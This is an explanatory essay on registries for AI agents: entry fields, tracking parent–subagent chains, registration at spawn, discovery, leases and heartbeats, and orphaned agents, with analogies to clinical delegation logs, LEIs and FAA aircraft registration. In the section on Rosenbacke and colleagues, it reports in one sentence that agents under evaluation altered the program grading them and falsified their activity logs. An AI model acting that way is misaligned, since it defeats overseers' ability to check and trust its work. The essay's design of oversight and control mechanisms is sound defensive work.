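Clinical trials usually record delegated tasks in a delegation log. Each line names a person and the tasks that person may carry out, such as obtaining a patient's consent or drawing blood, with start and end dates and the investigator's signature. If an inspector finds that a nurse gave a patient the trial drug on 3 May, the log shows whether she was authorized to do so that day, which a list of staff would not.

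An agent registry should record agents and tasks separately in the same way. Suppose the wholesaler's chair agent finishes with chairs and moves on to desks. If somebody overwrites the purpose in its entry, anyone tracing a supplier's complaint about the first week's emails will find the desk task instead of the chair task. The registry should close the record for the chair task and open a new one for desks under the same agent.

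The investigator usually knows the people she signs for, but the purchasing manager may never have heard of an agent started by her agent's subagent. Each registry entry should therefore show whether a person approved the agent's permissions or a parent agent granted them under a general authorisation. A delegation log also records only what people are allowed to do, so the wholesaler would still need a log of what its agents did alongside its registry.

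### The fields of an entry

Hadfield and colleagues propose an "agent profile", which an agent registers with a third party before dealing with others. It would normally contain a "bill of materials" with the agent's models, evaluations and provider, along with the principal and the scope of the agent's authority, including who granted it. The agent's goal is an additional field for cases where it matters. The profile is for a bank or supplier deciding whether to trust an agent, so it makes sense that it has no instructions for stopping one. The lack of a parent field in the standard contents is more surprising, since they call in the same article for identity systems to track agents' genealogy.

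In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) start with delegation inside an organisation. They point out that an agent stores its instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who gave the instruction has moved to another job. Their register gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions needed for that purpose, and an expiry date. They compare this to a power of attorney, a written document that gives a named person limited control and that the giver can revoke.

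They also want the system that watches an agent, never the agent itself, to record what the agent did. They mention that agents under evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. This is a good reason not to let agents fill in their own entries unchecked. But the register has no field for an agent's parent, so the purchasing manager couldn't tell from it that the chair agent had set up the price checker.

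*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's standards, proposes a registry modelled on the domain name system. Each record must include an identifier, the organisation that registered the agent, the date, and the hardware used to verify the agent's identity. A contact address for a human operator is optional. Drake calls the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department", although its records do not name any equivalent of the parents normally listed on a birth certificate.

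The draft suits long-lived agents better than subagents. A device's hardware can support the identity of only one agent in each section of the registry, so a dozen subagents on one laptop couldn't each have a hardware-based identity. They could register with software keys instead, but Drake recommends accepting no more than 20 such registrations an hour from one internet address, and the coding session with 79 subagents would have needed about 39 an hour.

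| Field | Hadfield and colleagues | Rosenbacke and colleagues | Drake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Yes, issued with the registration | Not specified | Yes |
| Parent | No | No | No |
| Principal | Yes | No | No |
| Named owner | No | Yes | Optional contact address |
| Purpose | Additional field | Yes | No |
| Permissions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start | No | No | Date of registration |
| Expiry | No | Yes | No |
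| Status | No | No | Yes |
| How to stop it | No | No | No |

The purchasing manager needed more than any one of the three provides. It would have been enough to combine their fields in one entry and add the agent's parent and a way to stop the agent. Here are three entries from the wholesaler's registry as they might look on the morning of Monday 9 November 2026, just after she closes the root agent.

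| Field | Root agent | Chair agent | Price checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 0001 | 0010 | 0031 |
| Parent | None | 0001 | 0010 |
| Root principal | The wholesaler | The wholesaler, through 0001 | The wholesaler, through 0001 |
| Named owner | Ana Ruiz, purchasing manager | Ana Ruiz | Ana Ruiz |
| Purpose | Find new suppliers for 400 products | Find suppliers of office chairs | Check chair prices every morning |
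| Permissions | Mailbox, $6,000 on the card, starting agents | Mailbox, $500 on the card, starting agents | Reading suppliers' websites |
| Start | 2 November, 09:00 | 2 November, 09:04 | 3 November, 06:00 |
| Expiry | 13 November | 11 November | 11 November |
| Status | Stopped | Running | Dormant until 06:00 tomorrow |
| How to stop it | Close the session in the purchasing software | Cancel the job at the company hosting it | Delete the 06:00 schedule on the office server |

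The manager can now see that the chair agent is still working and that the price checker will wake up the next morning. She can find them by searching for entries whose parent is 0001, then for entries whose parent is one of those, and so on. The row for the root principal also includes the root agent's number, so she can find the price checker directly even if the chair agent's entry is missing.

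Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person to write each purpose. Where there are too many subagents for that, the manager could write the root agent's purpose, and software could copy each subagent's purpose from the instruction its parent gave it. Anyone reading the purposes from top to bottom could then see where the job drifted from what the manager asked for.

The permissions field should describe an agent's access but never contain passwords, because anyone who broke into the registry could then use them. Software can also check that no agent has permissions its parent lacked. Data-protection law passes the same duties down the chain, but the wholesaler can give each agent less access than its parent. For example, the price checker doesn't need the mailbox, even though its parent has access to it.

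Instructions for stopping an agent have to be specific, because "contact IT" won't help outside office hours. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the authority to stop something as only a claim until somebody has used or tested it, so the field would be more useful if it also included the date of the last successful test.

### Proving who started an agent

The parent field is only useful if it is true. A hijacked agent could claim to belong to the wholesaler's family to shift the blame. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) studies this problem for agents hosted by different companies. Whenever one agent gives work to another, the hosting company produces a signed record listing the child, the claimed parent, the depth in the chain and an expiry time. The depth works like a DORA rank and helps reveal when someone has removed a link from the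 chain.

They compared three ways of signing the record. In two, only the company hosting the child agent signs. An attacker who steals that company's signing key can then attach a new agent to any parent whose record he can see, and the result looks valid. In the third, the company hosting the parent must also sign, so the attacker would need both companies' keys.

Liu and Yu tested the double signature in a small system in which one agent found another and gave it work. All 30 genuine tasks passed the check, and the system rejected a false claim made with only the child's key. The average task took 813 milliseconds with the signed evidence and 771 without it, a small difference for agents that run for minutes. Liu and Yu consider a single signature adequate where all the agents belong to one trusted organisation.

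However, a second signature can't show that the list is complete. The checker examines only the path somebody presents, from the root agent down to one descendant. A valid path to the wholesaler's ninth subagent doesn't show whether the other eleven are in the registry.

### How much of a family goes missing

Small gaps in reporting add up down the chain. Suppose a root agent spawns five agents, each of those spawns five more, and this continues until there are four generations below the root. The whole family has

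$$1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781$$

members. Suppose also that the root agent is in the registry and that each parent reports each of its children with probability 0.95. If a parent fails to report a child, the registry doesn't learn about that child's descendants either. These numbers are invented, and nobody should take 95% as a measured rate.

An agent in generation $k$ appears in the registry only if all $k$ links above it were reported, which has probability $0.95^k$ if the failures are independent. Generation $k$ has $5^k$ members, so the expected number in the registry is

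$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} (5 \times 0.95)^k = 1 + 4.75 + 22.56 + 107.17 + 509.07 \approx 645.$$

That is 82.5% of the family, even though parents reported 95% of their children. About 136 agents are missing. On average, registered parents failed to report only 34 of them, and the other 102 are missing because they descend from those 34. To register 95% of this family, parents would have to report about 98.7% of their children.

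The number of agents recorded can also vary widely around the average by chance. If the root agent fails to report one of its five children, the registry loses that child and all its descendants, which is 156 agents, or a fifth of them all. The chance of losing at least one such branch is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%.

In practice, reporting failures probably won't be independent, since agents that run on the same software will tend to fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, where either every link in a family is reported or none is, the expected number in the registry rises to 742. But one family in twenty then has only its root agent in the registry, which is much worse for the manager who owns that family.

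Most of this loss disappears if the software that starts each agent reports that agent directly to the registry, along with the identifiers of its parent and the root agent. A missing entry then no longer hides the agents below it. With the same 5% failure rate, independent for each agent, the registry would contain about 742 of the 781 agents.

Broken links would reveal some of the rest. If the chair agent has no entry but the price checker's entry lists it as the parent, the registry's keeper knows that an agent is missing and what its identifier is. In the example, nearly every missing agent that has children would be found this way, because the chance that all five of its children are missing too is less than one in three million. That brings the expected total to about 750, or 96%. The 31 or so agents still missing are all in the last generation, so they have no children whose entries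 would list them.

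## Getting every new agent into the registry

In the example of the 781 agents, most of the losses disappeared once the software that started each agent also reported it to the registry. That only works if every agent starts through such software. An agent can get into the registry when someone declares it, when the software that starts it writes the entry, or when discovery software finds it running.

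### Declaration, registration at spawn and discovery

To declare an agent, the purchasing manager fills in a registry form with the agent's purpose and permissions, then starts the agent. This takes a few minutes and needs no special software, and she can record a purpose that an observer could only guess at. But nothing connects the form to the agent, so she can start an agent without declaring it or declare one she never starts. She also can't declare subagents she doesn't know about. Her agent could declare them for her, but it might leave some out if it crashed or an intruder took control of it.

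With registration at spawn, an agent can't start another agent directly. When the chair agent needs a price checker, it sends a request to the software that runs the company's agents. That software already has a record of which agent sent the request, so it fills in the entry, including the parent, and then starts the price checker. The company has to buy or build this software and make every agent use it. The software misses agents that start some other way. For example, if the chair agent is allowed to run ordinary programs on the office server, it could install a different agent tool there and start agents with that.

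Discovery means searching for agents that are already running. Security software on laptops and servers looks for programs it recognises as agents. Other tools look for network traffic to AI companies, or for company accounts connected to an AI service. Someone then compares the results with the registry, finds the owner of each unlisted agent, and either registers the agent or shuts it down. This is the only one of the three methods that can catch an agent whose owner forgot it or hid it. However, the agent may already have done damage by then, and the search rarely shows which other agent started it or why. Sorting through the results takes staff time, and employees may object to the monitoring.

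The table shows which of the wholesaler's agents each method would probably catch.

| Agent | Declaration | Registration at spawn | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root agent | If the manager fills in the form | Yes | If it runs on a monitored machine |
| Chair agent | If the root agent reports it | Yes | If it runs on a monitored machine, but seldom with its parent |
| Subagent that runs for two seconds | Hardly ever | Yes | Only with continuous monitoring |
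| Price checker, dormant until 06:00 | If the chair agent reports it | Yes | Only if the search includes schedules |
| Agent that an intruder starts on the office server | No | Only if he uses the company's software | If the security software recognises it |
| Assistant on an employee's personal account | If the employee mentions it | No | Only on a company device or network |

Registration at spawn does best for agents that the company means to run, and discovery is a useful check on the rest.

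### Making an entry a condition of access

People will use the approved software more reliably if agents can't do much without it. A company can refuse to give an agent credentials, computing power or tools until the agent has an entry in the registry.

Suppose the chair agent needs a subagent to order samples. It sends a request that states the task and the permissions the subagent needs. The registry's software checks that the chair agent has those permissions itself, then creates an entry. A separate service looks up the entry and issues a password that only the new subagent may use. The password expires when the entry does. The server then starts the subagent, and the mailbox and payment system reject any agent without such a password.

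A subagent has to be registered before it starts. If it started first and the registration then failed, an unlisted agent would be running. If the registration succeeds and the start fails, the registry lists an agent that isn't running. That is a nuisance, but an agent that never started can't take actions such as emailing suppliers.

This gate is much weaker if agents can share passwords, because a subagent that borrows the chair agent's mailbox password doesn't need a registry entry of its own. The mailbox should therefore accept each password only from the place where its agent is running, and only until the password expires.

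A company can stop an unregistered agent from running by refusing it computing power, but only on machines the company controls. Refusing it credentials works wherever the agent runs, but has no effect if the agent only reads public websites. A company that can do both should, since each measure covers cases the other misses.

The delay from each check is usually small. Even at 300 milliseconds a check, the top of Arbel and colleagues' estimate, the 79 coding subagents would have waited a combined 24 seconds over two hours. An outage is more serious because no new agent can start while the registry is down. Administrative changes can also cut off legitimate agents. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned customers that agents registered only through an old interface would stop working unless someone re-registered them before 15 June 2026. A company that blocks unregistered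 agents needs a backup registry and someone to read the provider's notices.

### "No LEI, no trade"

Financial regulators built a gate like this for companies. A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company, fund or other organisation in financial transactions. According to *Legal Entity Identifier (LEI)*, a briefing by the EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA, an applicant chooses an issuer, submits its own name, address, legal form and any majority owner, and pays a fee. The issuer checks the details, usually against an official source such as a national business register, and issues the code within 24 to 48 hours. Anyone can look up the code for free in a database run by the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit.

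On 3 January 2018 an EU law, the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR), made LEIs compulsory for many more organisations. An investment firm had to obtain the LEI of any client that was a legal entity before trading on its behalf. XBRL International's *LEI reaches 1 million mark* calls this the "No LEI, No Trade" rule. According to ESMA, the firm must check that the code has the right format, appears in the database and belongs to that client.

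Organisations rushed to register. Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, reported monthly figures that show this in two consecutive posts titled *GLEIF Published the Quarterly Global LEI System Business Report* (both Wolf, 2018).

| Month | LEIs issued |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | 5,601 |
| February 2017 | 5,818 |
| March 2017 | 7,412 |
| October 2017 | 105,525 |
| November 2017 | 118,195 |
| December 2017 | 163,059 |
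| January 2018 | 95,820 |
| February 2018 | 39,963 |
| March 2018 | 31,570 |

Issuers handed out 77% of 2017's new LEIs in the last three months of the year, and the total nearly doubled over the year to about 953,000. Wolf attributes the rush mainly to the new rule, and the timing supports this. His suggestion that the high numbers in early 2018 might reflect a growing understanding of the benefits of LEIs is less convincing, because many organisations had missed the deadline.

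Two weeks before the rule took effect, ESMA (2017) announced that some investment firms would not get LEIs from all their clients in time. For six months, it let a firm serve a client without an LEI if the firm first obtained the documents to apply for one on the client's behalf. ESMA's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* reports that coverage then rose significantly, so ESMA did not extend the concession. The wholesaler could introduce its own gate the same way. For the first few weeks, an unlisted agent requesting the mailbox would get a provisional entry and limited access, and somebody would have to complete the entry before the concession ended.

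After the concession, regulators also began to check dates. Finansinspektionen's *Esma publishes new information regarding the LEI requirements under MiFIR* (2018), a notice from Sweden's financial regulator, explains that trades after 2 July would fail a check if they were made before the client's LEI was first registered. An agent registry could run the same check by comparing an agent's first recorded action with the start date of its entry. This would expose agents that were registered only after they had acted.

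The rule has been much less effective at keeping entries current. Holders are supposed to renew their LEI every year, when the issuer checks the details again. If they don't, the issuer changes its status from "issued" to "lapsed". Wolf (2017), in *The Power of Transparency*, reported that about 30% of LEIs had been lapsed since the start of 2015. A lapsed LEI remains valid, and the issuer had no way to penalise its holder.

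Organisations that registered in the rush were at first no less likely than others to renew on time. Wolf (2019) found that holders renewed over 72% of the LEIs from the last quarter of 2017 on time, when the overall renewal rate was 70.1%. The overall rate had fallen to 57.1% by the second quarter of 2026, with Japan highest at 89.8%, according to Kech (2026) in *The LEI in Numbers*. LEI Worldwide (2026), a company that sells LEI registrations, calculated from GLEIF's statistics that 1,159,878 LEIs had lapsed by April 2026, or 38% of those belonging to organisations that still operate. This is lower than the 43% one might infer from the renewal rate, because that rate leaves out LEIs less than a year old.

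GLEIF's headline total, which Kech reports as over 3.1 million "active" LEIs, includes more than a million that are not up to date. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Reporting Data Dictionary* (2022) defines a lapsed LEI as active if its holder still operates.

One likely reason for the lapses is that a client can keep trading without renewing its LEI. According to ESMA's briefing, investment firms must keep their own details up to date but need not make sure a client's are current. Under MiFIR, a trade report can therefore go through with a lapsed LEI for the client, but not for the firm that executes the trade (Perrott, 2025, *LEI Status Requirements*). To avoid this with agents, the service that issues passwords should check that each agent's entry exists and hasn't expired.

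A gate is also a good place to collect new information. In May 2017 the LEI system began asking organisations about their parent companies. By the end of that year 61% had answered, and by mid-2026 the figure was 99%, including every organisation that registered or renewed that quarter. Under GLEIF's definition, reasons for not naming a parent also count as answers. An agent registry could require each entry to name a parent or state that the agent is a root agent, but it should count the two separately.

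### Registration open to everyone

An LEI costs money and an issuer checks the applicant, so few people would register a company that doesn't exist. ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents, has no such checks. Its registries are meant to help agents from different organisations find and trust one another, and they run on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. Anyone with a blockchain account can register an agent for a transaction fee. The owner receives a transferable numbered token. The owner can also add a link to a file describing the agent and its services, at registration or later, but doesn't have to.

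In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains from the launch, in late January and early February 2026, to 13 May. For each, they checked whether the owner had ever added a link, whether the link led to a file in the required format, and whether that file declared a service through which others could use the agent. They call an entry "never activated" if its link was still empty on 13 May.

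| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Never activated | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

The last row amounts to roughly 12,000 entries, or 7% of the total. The true number of working agents could be lower, because a service declared in a file may not respond. It could also be somewhat higher, because an agent can run without a link in its entry, though nobody could find or use such an agent through the registry.

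On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 entries, almost half the total, with up to 182 in a single transaction. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 entries, which were created in under eight hours on launch day and belonged to only 394 wallets. Of these entries, 2,144 had a link, and just 72 of the links led to readable data.

Xiong and colleagues found that most owners who added a link after registration did so quickly; on Ethereum, 92% did so within a day. An entry that is still empty after a week will probably stay empty, though some owners may have been reserving an identity for later, which is legitimate.

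Requiring a complete file wouldn't solve this, because people can easily copy one from a template. Most entries on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, yet hardly any declared a service. Among those with a usable description, 91.2% advertised trading, and two templates accounted for 85.2%.

ERC-8004 also lets users rate agents, which could help separate the real ones from the rest. However, the median cost of submitting a rating on Base was $0.0027, and one top rating was typically enough to raise an agent's average above 90 out of 100. On all three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings included no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent.

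When registration is open and nearly free, and nothing ties an entry to a running agent, most entries can end up with no working agent behind them. Xiong and colleagues recommend adopting a standard test of whether an agent is live and excluding entries that fail it from search results. The wholesaler's private registry is less exposed to this problem because its staff gain little by listing agents that don't exist. They might still create spare entries in advance to avoid waiting at the gate. Registration at spawn prevents this if starting an agent is the only way to create an entry.

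### 18,000 agents at a company that had approved 300

*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a large American company switched on CrowdStrike's software for finding agents and discovered 18,000 active on its computers, though it had approved only 300. CrowdStrike sells the software, and its president, Michael Sentonas, presented the case at the product's launch without naming the customer.

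The company had approved fewer than 2% of its agents if the 300 and the 18,000 count the same thing, but they may not. The 18,000 included the coding tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro, and CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were in use without permission. If the 300 were approved products and the 18,000 were installed copies, ten approved tools on 1,800 computers each would account for all 18,000. That figure may also be too low as a count of running agents, because a search that counts each installed tool once would count the coding session with 79 subagents as one agent.

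Even if every copy was approved, discovery would have been useful, if only to find which computers to check after a warning about a faulty tool. A list of 300 approvals would not have shown that.

CrowdStrike also demonstrated software that automatically found an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with the company's identity system. This gets agents into the registry quickly, but an automatic entry can make an agent look approved when nobody has reviewed it. The registry should mark such an entry as "found", and the agent should get no further access until a named owner claims it and states its purpose.

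### Microsoft's registry

Some companies can already buy a registry that combines several of these methods. Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent 365 as a single inventory of an organisation's agents, where administrators can also quarantine unapproved ones. Microsoft states that its own agents and those that customers build with its Copilot Studio tool enter the registry automatically. Developers can register others through a programming interface.

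Microsoft is adding ways to find the rest. WWT's *Microsoft Agent 365, now generally available, expands capabilities and integrations*, a reseller's copy of a Microsoft announcement, describes software that finds agents on Windows computers. The software first covered OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, and can block the common ways of running it. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) also listed a feature in development that would add agents from other companies' AI platforms to the registry, with general release planned for July. Microsoft uses the system on its own agents, which number in the hundreds of thousands, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (2026).

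All of these routes bring in agents that somebody has built, installed or connected. A subagent that starts halfway through a job and ends an hour later may not pass through any of them, and Microsoft advises against giving identical copies of an agent separate identities. The wholesaler should therefore expect to see its purchasing agent in such a registry, but not necessarily the twelve subagents. Before buying a registry, it can test this by having an agent start three subagents and counting the new entries.

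### Agents that no gate covers

An employee of a wholesaler might give a supplier list to an AI agent on her own phone, through a subscription she pays for. The agent uses none of the company's computers or passwords, so the company can't deny it access until it is registered. If she connects it to the company mailbox, the mail system can block the connection until the agent is registered. Otherwise the company will probably learn about the agent only if she mentions it. A quick form and a promise not to punish late declarations would get more of these agents registered than a threat of dismissal.

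Other agents work for the wholesaler on another company's platform. If an AI company runs the chair agent on its own servers, it can start subagents there without using the wholesaler's software. The wholesaler could require by contract that the AI company report each subagent that needs an entry, and its parent, before the subagent starts work. The wholesaler would then have to trust those reports, much as a controller relies on its processor to name the firms further down the chain. Suppliers' agents are outside the wholesaler's registry, even when they answer the wholesaler's emails.

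Agents built on open-weight models are the hardest to register. Anyone can download such a model and run it on a private computer, so no AI company can refuse service to an unregistered agent. Discovery software may find the agent on an office laptop, but not on a former employee's home computer. Some owners also have good reason to keep their agents off any list.

They may still need something from a business that can refuse them. The LEI rule reached companies outside the EU because European investment firms had to ask every client, wherever it was based, for a code. A bank or telephone company could demand a registry entry before letting an agent make payments or calls. This requirement would cover an open-weight agent that orders furniture in the wholesaler's name with a stolen card number, if the bank could tell it was dealing with an agent. It would not cover an agent that only sends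 suppliers false emails from a free account.

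## Keeping entries current when agents last minutes

Even if every new agent gets an entry, the registry goes out of date as agents start and end. If the report of a start arrives late, the agent runs for a while without an entry, as an *unlisted agent*. If the report of an end arrives late, the registry keeps a *ghost entry* for an agent that no longer runs. Unlisted agents are the worse problem, but ghost entries can also do harm. The purchasing manager might spend the afternoon trying to track down agents that ended that morning while a live one keeps emailing suppliers.

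### How fast the list goes wrong

Suppose a company much larger than the wholesaler starts 6,000 agents an hour. The coding session with 79 subagents started about 39 an hour, so it would take roughly 150 such sessions running at once to reach that rate. Each agent runs for ten minutes on average. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the number running at any time. In a steady state, it equals the rate at which agents start, $\lambda$, multiplied by the average time each one runs, $W$:

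$$L = \lambda W = 6{,}000 \text{ per hour} \times \tfrac{1}{6} \text{ hour} = 1{,}000.$$

Now suppose that software writes each entry five minutes after the agent starts. A running agent is unlisted if it started less than five minutes ago. How many such agents there are depends on how much lifetimes vary. A simple assumption is that they are exponential, which means that an agent is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already run. A share $e^{-t/10}$ of agents then lasts longer than $t$ minutes, and the same share of the agents running now started more than $t$ minutes ago. The unlisted share is therefore

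$$1 - e^{-5/10} \approx 0.39,$$

or about 393 of the 1,000. If every agent ran for exactly ten minutes, 500 would be unlisted. No pattern of lifetimes could make it worse than that, because only 500 agents start in five minutes.

Ghost entries are registry entries for agents that have already ended. Suppose 1,000 agents are running, 100 end each minute, and new entries appear on time. If each entry stays for an hour after its agent ends, the registry holds 6,000 ghost entries alongside the 1,000 live ones. If entries stay for only one minute, it holds 100 ghost entries.

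The same delays cause almost no problems when agents last for months. Each row of this table describes a company with 1,000 agents running at any time.

| Average lifetime | Agents started per hour | Unlisted, if entries are five minutes late | Ghosts, if dead entries stay an hour | Share of agents that a weekly scan sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 393 | 6,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 42 | 3 | 42 | 14% |
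| 90 days | 0.5 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | 96% |

Weekly scans are a realistic standard for ordinary computers. *BOD 23-01*, a 2022 order from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, required civilian federal agencies to scan their networks automatically for connected devices every seven days. Servers and printers stay in place for years, so a week's delay in recording one does little harm. But the company in the example starts about a million agents a week, and a scan finds only the 1,000 running at that moment.

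The order excluded short-lived assets such as containers, the sealed-off packages in which many programs run. Agents often run in containers, so an inventory that followed the order could miss them. CISA also required agencies to be able to start an extra search within 72 hours of a request, a period in which the company would start another 432,000 agents.

### Leases and renewal signals

A *lease* is a time limit after which an entry lapses unless something renews it. When the chair agent starts, its entry might be valid for one minute. Before the minute is up, the agent or the software running it sends a renewal signal, often called a heartbeat, and the registry extends the entry. A crashed agent can't report its own end, but the signals stop, so its entry lapses anyway.

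In several designs for agent systems, registrations expire unless renewed. One is the platform for agents on routers and other devices that Nexilume Research describes in *Nexus* (2026). *Co-TAP* (2025), a proposed protocol for interaction between agents, has temporary services renew every 15 seconds and deletes any that go 60 seconds without renewing. If 6,000 agents ended each hour, that rule would leave at most 100 entries for agents that had already ended. The registry checks permanent services itself and marks any that fail as unhealthy without deleting them.

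A shorter renewal interval makes the registry more accurate but increases traffic. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a draft standard by Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), lets each agent choose an interval between one second and five minutes. A server marks the agent "unreachable" after two and a half intervals without a signal. Agents that crash do so, on average, half an interval after their last signal, so they still appear to be running for about two more intervals. If all 6,000 agents an hour ended by crashing, ten-second intervals would leave about 33 dead agents on the list and require 100 signals a second. Five-minute intervals would require only three signals a second, but would leave about 1,000 dead agents on the list, as many as were alive.

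A heartbeat doesn't prove that an agent is doing anything useful, because one part of a program can keep sending signals while the part doing the work has frozen. Gosmar and colleagues suggest sending signals from the main part of the program, with a counter that rises whenever the agent completes a step. If the counter stops while a task is in progress, the server marks the agent "stalled". Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that a hijacked agent can send false signals indefinitely.

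Agents that exist only for a single request can't send regular signals. The draft recommends that the platform hosting them report on their behalf, using one identifier for all the short-lived copies. This works for subagents that last 20 milliseconds, but not for copies that somebody can stop separately.

### When a live agent misses its renewal

A renewal can be lost because the network dropped it or the registry was down. If the registry then deletes the entry, the agent becomes unlisted. The registry should instead keep the entry and mark the agent as not responding, so that somebody can investigate. *TessIndex* (2026), a proposed identity system for agents, similarly marks an entry as expired or inactive after a missed renewal but preserves its history.

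False alarms are common at this scale. Suppose each of the 1,000 running agents sends a signal every ten seconds and the network loses one signal in a hundred at random. The network would then lose two signals in a row from the same agent about 36 times an hour. Each time, a server following the draft standard would mark a healthy agent unreachable for about five seconds, until the next signal arrived.

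Restoring an agent automatically is reasonable if it only reads catalogues, but riskier if it holds the payment card. Somebody may have started a replacement while the agent was silent, and both could order the same forty chairs. *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents that run a smart home, refuses a returning agent that tries to use an expired lease. The agent must catch up on what has changed in the house before requesting new authorisation. *SemDHT* (2026), a design for finding agents without a central directory, also allows renewal only before the lease expires, after which the agent must go through full certification again. For agents that can spend money, the wholesaler should copy these stricter designs and wait for the old agent's password to expire before starting a replacement.

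If the registry is down for a minute, all 1,000 agents may miss their renewals, and a system that cuts off access when a lease expires would stop the whole company's work. The registry should therefore extend every lease, and the password that goes with it, by the length of the outage. Some dead agents will stay on the list during that time, but that is a smaller problem than stopping the company's work.

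### Closing the entry when the agent ends

Most agents end normally, so the registry doesn't need to wait for their leases to run out. The software that started the agent can watch its process, the operating system's record of a running program. Once the process has ended, and not before, the software should withdraw the agent's password and record the end time in the entry. If it closed the entry first and the agent then failed to stop, the agent would be running unlisted.

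With this arrangement, leases are a backup for crashes that also take down the watching software. If 99% of entries close within a second and the other 1% lapse after a minute, the company has about three ghost entries at any time instead of 6,000. Closed entries should move to an archive, because a supplier may complain about an agent weeks after it ended.

### Subagents whose parent has ended

An *orphan agent* is a running agent whose parent or responsible owner is gone. The wholesaler's chair agent became one when the purchasing manager closed the root agent. Ordinary software has the same problem, and programmers' solutions differ in what happens to the orphan.

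Linux and other Unix-like operating systems keep a tree of processes and record the number of each process's parent. When a process ends, its entry stays in the list until the parent collects the result. This leftover entry, called a zombie, is a kind of ghost entry. If the parent ends first, the child keeps running and the system gives it a new parent, often process number 1. If the root agent ended first in this way, the chair agent would keep emailing suppliers, but its record would no longer show that the root agent had started it. *Quine* (2026) describes agents that run as processes of this kind and report their outcome to the parent when they end.

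Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, lets one record name another as its owner. If someone deletes the owner, Kubernetes by default removes the owner's record at once and deletes its dependents, the records that name it as owner, soon afterwards. In "foreground" mode, the owner's record normally stays, marked as being deleted, until the dependents are gone. An administrator can also choose to keep the dependents, and Kubernetes then removes their link to the owner. Deleting a program's record doesn't guarantee that the program has stopped, because a machine that has lost its connection may keep running it.

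Structured concurrency is a style of programming in which a task can't finish until every task it started has finished. If one of them fails, the program usually cancels the rest. Under this rule, the root agent could not close while the chair agent was still working. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a looser version. A parent agent writes a script that starts as many subagents as the work needs, and the parent receives their combined output once all have finished. The script uses Python's gather function, which lets the remaining tasks keep running when one fails, whereas the newer TaskGroup cancels them. Both work only inside one program, so neither can stop a subagent on another company's servers.

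The foreground mode in Kubernetes is the best model for the wholesaler's registry. The root agent's status was "stopped" while the chair agent was still running. If its status had stayed "stopping" until all its descendants had ended, the manager would have known the job wasn't finished.

The registry can also refuse to renew an agent's lease after its parent has ended. If leases last one minute and the manager closes the root agent of the family of 781, its children's leases expire within a minute, their children's within two, and the last generation's within four. If the registry checks the root agent as well as the parent before each renewal, every lease expires within one minute. A limit on depth also shortens the wait. *EffGen* (2026), a toolkit for agents built on small models, allows three levels of subagents by default. But an expired lease stops an agent only if its passwords expire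 at the same time or the software running it shuts it down.

Some agents should keep running after their parent agents finish. For example, the manager may want the daily price checks to continue after the chair agent has finished. She can adopt the price checker by making herself directly responsible for it and giving it a new expiry date. The entry should also keep the original parent's number, which the Unix approach loses.

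*Prime Agent* (2026) describes a system that deliberately keeps agents running when a user disconnects. A background program owns the sessions and preserves the links between parents and subagents, so the user can reconnect later. This helps anyone who closes a laptop during a long job, but users have to know that closing the window doesn't stop the work.

### How the US aircraft register introduced expiry

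US aircraft registrations had no expiry date until 2010. Owners were supposed to report when they sold or scrapped an aircraft or changed address, and heirs were supposed to report an owner's death, but many never did. In *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010), the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that about a third of its 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate.

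From 1980 the FAA asked owners for a report when it had seen no registration activity for three years, but it later told them not to reply if nothing had changed. If no reply came, the aircraft might still be flying with the same owner, or it might have been scrapped. The agency could revoke a registration, but many of its notices came back undelivered. It kept those aircraft on the list because a new owner might be flying one, and reissuing its number could leave two aircraft with the same registration.

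From October 2010, existing registrations expired in batches over three years unless the owner registered again. New registrations then had to be renewed every three years, so an entry was now removed if its owner did nothing. The FAA compared three renewal periods, with costs over 20 years in 2007 dollars.

| Rule | Projected error rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 36.5% | $8.4 million |
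| Renewal every 7 years | 21.7% | $7.5 million |
| Renewal every 5 years | 12.5% | $13.8 million |
| Renewal every 3 years | 5.7% | $29.9 million |

Flying's *50,000 U.S. Airplanes Disappear* reports that the register fell from 359,942 aircraft in September 2010 to 342,937 at the end of 2012. Another 36,803 expired registrations were awaiting removal, which would bring the total drop to about 15%. *The Effect of Re-Registration*, by aviation forum member rwanttaja, starts from a different total and also finds a drop of about 15% over nearly three years.

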